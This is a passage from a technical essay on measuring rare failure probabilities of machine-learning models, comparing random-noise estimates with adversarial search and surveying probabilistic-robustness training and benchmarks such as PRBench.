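With p = 10⁻⁶, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the reported rate is 0.01000089, compared with 0.01 for a model that never fails. A tester who knew r and f exactly could subtract the false positives, but would need more than a trillion responses to estimate p to within 10%, compared with 10⁸ with a perfect judge. In practice, the tester would also have to measure f to about seven decimal places, which takes roughly another trillion responses known to be harmless.

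Importance sampling and splitting don't remove this floor, because they estimate the total probability of all responses the judge labels as successes. In this example, only about one in 11,000 of those responses is a real failure, so a sampler guided by the judge's score may use nearly all its samples on false positives.

People can check a sample of the responses the judge flags and multiply the estimate by the judge's precision divided by its recall, as *SCARCE* does. When false positives are this common, they would have to read about 1.1 million flagged responses to find 100 real failures. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a manageable amount of checking requires a judge with a false-positive rate of about 10⁻⁶ or lower.

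## What the estimated probability says about a real attacker

Even a perfect estimator with a perfect judge measures only how often random draws succeed, and an attacker doesn't have to draw at random. Webb and colleagues concede that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Their method can also miss the failures such an adversary would use, because the total probability of these failures may be below the floor at which a run stops, or even zero.

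### Searching instead of drawing

The linear example shows how little protection a small p can give. The table compares three ways of finding a successful perturbation, at two values of p.

| | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws until the first success, on average | 10⁶ calls | 10¹² calls |
| Splitting with two perturbations and 50 moves per round | about 1,400 calls | about 2,800 calls |
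| One step along the gradient, then a check | 3 calls | 3 calls |
| Length of the shortest successful perturbation | 4.75 | 7.03 |

Multilevel splitting is itself an attack, since it finds successful perturbations using only the model's scores. The number of calls it needs here is proportional to the free energy, −log p, so lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the calls an attacker must make. An attacker who has the gradient needs no extra calls, but the perturbation must be 48% longer.

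These figures assume that 50 moves produce an independent sample and that the gradient points directly toward the failure region. If the score contains no information about where the successes are, as with Wu and Hilton's cryptographic hash, a search does no better than random sampling, and 1/p is a fair measure of the attacker's work.

### Distance and dimension

When the boundary of the failure region is flat, as in the linear example, p determines how far the attacker has to go. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, the distance is

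r = −σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A typical draw has length σ√d. The distance r doesn't depend on d, so the ratio of the draw's length to r grows like √d. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, where the nearest success is at distance 0.23. A typical draw has length 0.17 in three dimensions, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 24 times the distance the attacker needs to go.

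Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that the ratio is of order √d for typical linear classifiers and for other classifiers whose boundary is roughly flat near the image. An exception is a linear classifier that uses only one pixel. If the noise is uniform on every pixel, the problem is then one-dimensional, and the attacker gains nothing from the other pixels. Franceschi and colleagues tested the theory on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19, a large image classifier, and it accurately predicted how much noise would change the label in 1.5% of draws.

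Ford and colleagues ran a similar test on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of draws fail and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest failure. Most images were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The network trained on attacked images deviated the most, and its failures were further away than predicted. An MNIST network also trained on attacked images was a clearer exception, since it resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise.

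Whether or not a model's boundary is flat, if its failure region has probability p below one half, at least half of all noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of that region. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that of all failure regions with probability p, a flat-sided one is the furthest from a typical noisy image. An attacker who starts from a noisy image therefore doesn't have far to go, even when p is tiny.

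A small p doesn't guarantee that the nearest success is far away. For example, if the noise has σ = 1 in 784 dimensions and the failure region is a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 1.5 from the original image, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5, about a ninth of the length in the linear example. The probability that the noise lands in the ball is below 10⁻⁹⁶⁰, so a splitting run with Webb and colleagues' floor of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ should return zero.

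### What the probability is still good for

Rice and colleagues object that worst-case loss can depend on regions of practically no volume. This objection is convincing when nobody is searching for those regions. It also has some merit when an attacker has imprecise control, such as someone who must print a pattern and rely on a camera to record it accurately, because a tiny region is hard to hit even on purpose. It is much less convincing when the attacker can submit exact pixel values.

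Webb and colleagues reply that many failures arise by chance, and that it is often unrealistic to expect a large network to have no failures near an input. Some attackers also rely on random sampling. Someone who sends the same request to a language model a thousand times draws a random response each time, and p is the chance that each attempt succeeds.

The probability can also distinguish between models that all fail a worst-case test. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents PRBench results for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained on noisy images. Both have 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. Under uniform noise of radius 0.12, the first keeps 47% of its correct predictions and the second keeps 70%.

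Random draws can also expose defences that only appear to work. Ford and colleagues examined several ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already broken. These defences had seemed effective because they denied attack algorithms a useful gradient. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Testing with noise doesn't require a gradient, so it would have raised doubts about the defences early on.

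### Tolerating a small share of failures

In probabilistically robust learning, the compromise that Robey and colleagues propose between the average and the worst case, a model counts as robust on an image if p is at most the tolerance ρ. For training, they replace this yes-or-no condition with the average of the worst share ρ of the losses, which finance calls the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It equals

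min over α of { α + E[max(0, ℓ(x) − α)]/ρ }

The algorithm draws a batch of random perturbations, adjusts α in a few steps until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and then changes the network's weights to reduce those losses.

Robey and colleagues prove that this can avoid the usual conflict between robustness and accuracy. They consider two classes of Gaussian data, a linear classifier, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. The loss of accuracy shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but doesn't shrink at ρ = 0.

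In a ball of radius ε with 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the volume is only about 0.04ε from the centre, and one that cuts off a millionth is less than 0.09ε away. A classifier that is allowed to fail on a millionth of the ball therefore needs less than a tenth of the margin that full robustness requires. This geometry makes the tolerance easier to meet, but it also leaves failures well within reach of an attacker who can search for them.

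Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with noise and attacks of radius 8/255, show both effects. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under noise | Correct under attack | p at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| On attacked images | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

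The new method has the highest share of images with a small p and keeps nearly all of the ordinary accuracy, but it gives no protection against the attack.

### How the choice of μ changes the ranking

Changing the perturbation distribution μ can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose a perturbation has two independent Gaussian coordinates, one for fine detail and one for brightness. Model A fails when the detail coordinate exceeds 3, and model B fails when the brightness coordinate exceeds 4. Compare two versions of μ with the same total variance:

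| Standard deviations (detail, brightness) | p for model A | p for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.00135 | 0.00003 |
| 0.6 and 1.28 | 0.0000003 | 0.00089 |

Under the first distribution, A is about 43 times as likely to fail as B. Under the second, B is about 3,000 times as likely to fail as A. The attacker's distances are 3 and 4 under both distributions.

Ford and colleagues found that their attack-trained CIFAR-10 network did better than the ordinary one on noisy images but much worse on images with the most severe change of contrast. On those, it was right 55.3% of the time, against 85.7% for the ordinary network. Seemingly trivial details, such as JPEG compression, can also matter. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on very noisy images, but only 10% accurate on JPEG versions of similar images.

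Switching between similar kinds of noise can have little effect. In PRBench, the networks trained with Gaussian and Laplace noise swap ranks when the test noise of radius 0.08 changes from uniform to Gaussian, but they differ by only 0.1 percentage points under either noise. A network trained on adversarial attacks scores higher than both under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise at every radius tested.

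### Does training against attacks also lower p?

PRBench was built mainly to compare training methods, and it covers 13 of them on seven datasets and ten network architectures. The table gives results for one mid-sized network on CIFAR-10. The noise columns and the last column include only images the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Still correct, noise 0.03 | Still correct, noise 0.12 | p at most 1%, noise 0.03 |
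|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% |
| Gradient attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 98.24% |

Training on gradient attacks cuts the average success probability from 2.36% to 0.37% at radius 0.03, and from 53% to 5% at radius 0.12. This fits the geometry, since moving a flat boundary away from the image also means that less of the noise crosses it. Training on random noise also lowers p here, but accuracy under AutoAttack remains zero. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improves resistance to attack. The two findings are compatible, because a test at one fixed radius can miss a modest increase in the distance to the boundary.

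*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AT-PR, a hybrid method that runs several attacks on each training image and trains on the successful perturbation surrounded by the largest region in which the model always fails. This should remove more of the failure region's volume than training on the perturbation with the highest loss. In the paper's tests on 38 models, AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than worst-case training did. AT-PR also does better in PRBench, but by a small margin. It has 12% to 14% fewer failures than ordinary attack training in the two noise columns, and takes 160 seconds per epoch instead of 30.

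Based on results like these, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at p. Attack training lowers accuracy without noise by 11 points, although they describe the improvement it brings as coming "for free".

That loss of accuracy also explains much of the apparent conflict with Robey and colleagues, who ranked their own method above attack training. They counted all test images, while PRBench counts only those that the network gets right without noise. If we divide Robey and colleagues' figures by accuracy without noise, attack training rises to about 98% and their method to about 94%, so the order reverses. If we instead multiply the last column of the PRBench table by accuracy without noise, uniform-noise training leads with 89%, and attack training comes last with 82%. (Both conversions are approximate, because noise occasionally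 corrects a wrong label.)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that including misclassified images may be inconsistent, because a model that is reliably wrong isn't robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares the prediction with the true label, so an image the model reliably misclassifies counts as a failure. Their version suits somebody who wants to know how often a deployed system will be right, while PRBench's version isolates the effect of the noise. At radius 0.12, attack training beats uniform-noise training under either version, by about 79% to 66% when all images count.

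Training on gradient attacks also carries over less well to new images than training on uniform noise. At radius 0.03, probabilistic robustness drops from training images to test images by 11.4 points with gradient attacks and 4.8 points with uniform noise. These drops must count all images, because a test figure of 99.63% plus 11.4 points would exceed 100%. None of the results covers failure probabilities around one in a million, so they don't show which kind of training is best at removing very rare failures.

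### What attack-based tests report

Attack-based tests usually report robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attacks fail within a given distance. This is only an upper bound on the share that are truly safe. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) point out that the bound depends on the attack, so it may not rank models correctly. In PRBench, for example, the CVaR network classifies 33% of images correctly under a 20-step gradient attack but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Mu and Lim also criticize probabilistic robustness, because the tolerance ρ needs its own justification and a sample-based test adds a confidence level.

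An attack-based test also depends on a choice about which perturbations count, much as p depends on μ. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, using several measures of perturbation size. Robust accuracy was on average 12.3 points lower across these measures than under the usual limit on the largest change to any pixel, and 23.5 points lower under the worst measure.

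*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single distance with a curve showing the share of images on which attacks fail at each permitted perturbation size. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. The researchers combine several of these attacks and divide 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among them, counting a forward pass as one query and a gradient as another. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

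To compare attacks, they measure how close each one comes to the best result from the whole pool. At 12,000 queries, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 new models when size was measured by the sum of the pixel changes, on 12 when measured by Euclidean length, and on 10 when measured by the largest change to any pixel. Rankings of defences at a single distance depended heavily on the distance chosen. When they varied the permitted Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. They therefore rank defences by the area under the whole curve, relative to a curve that takes the most robust model's result on each image.

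A minimum-norm attack estimates how small a successful change can be, which p alone doesn't show. Each distance it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A measured p can help detect a weak attack. If 1% of Gaussian draws with σ = 0.1 fail, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of a failure. If an attack that starts from those noisy images typically needs a longer perturbation, it must be missing closer failures. Ford and colleagues made this comparison for five networks, using a 200-step attack on noisy copies of each image, and the distances they found were close to the theoretical limit.
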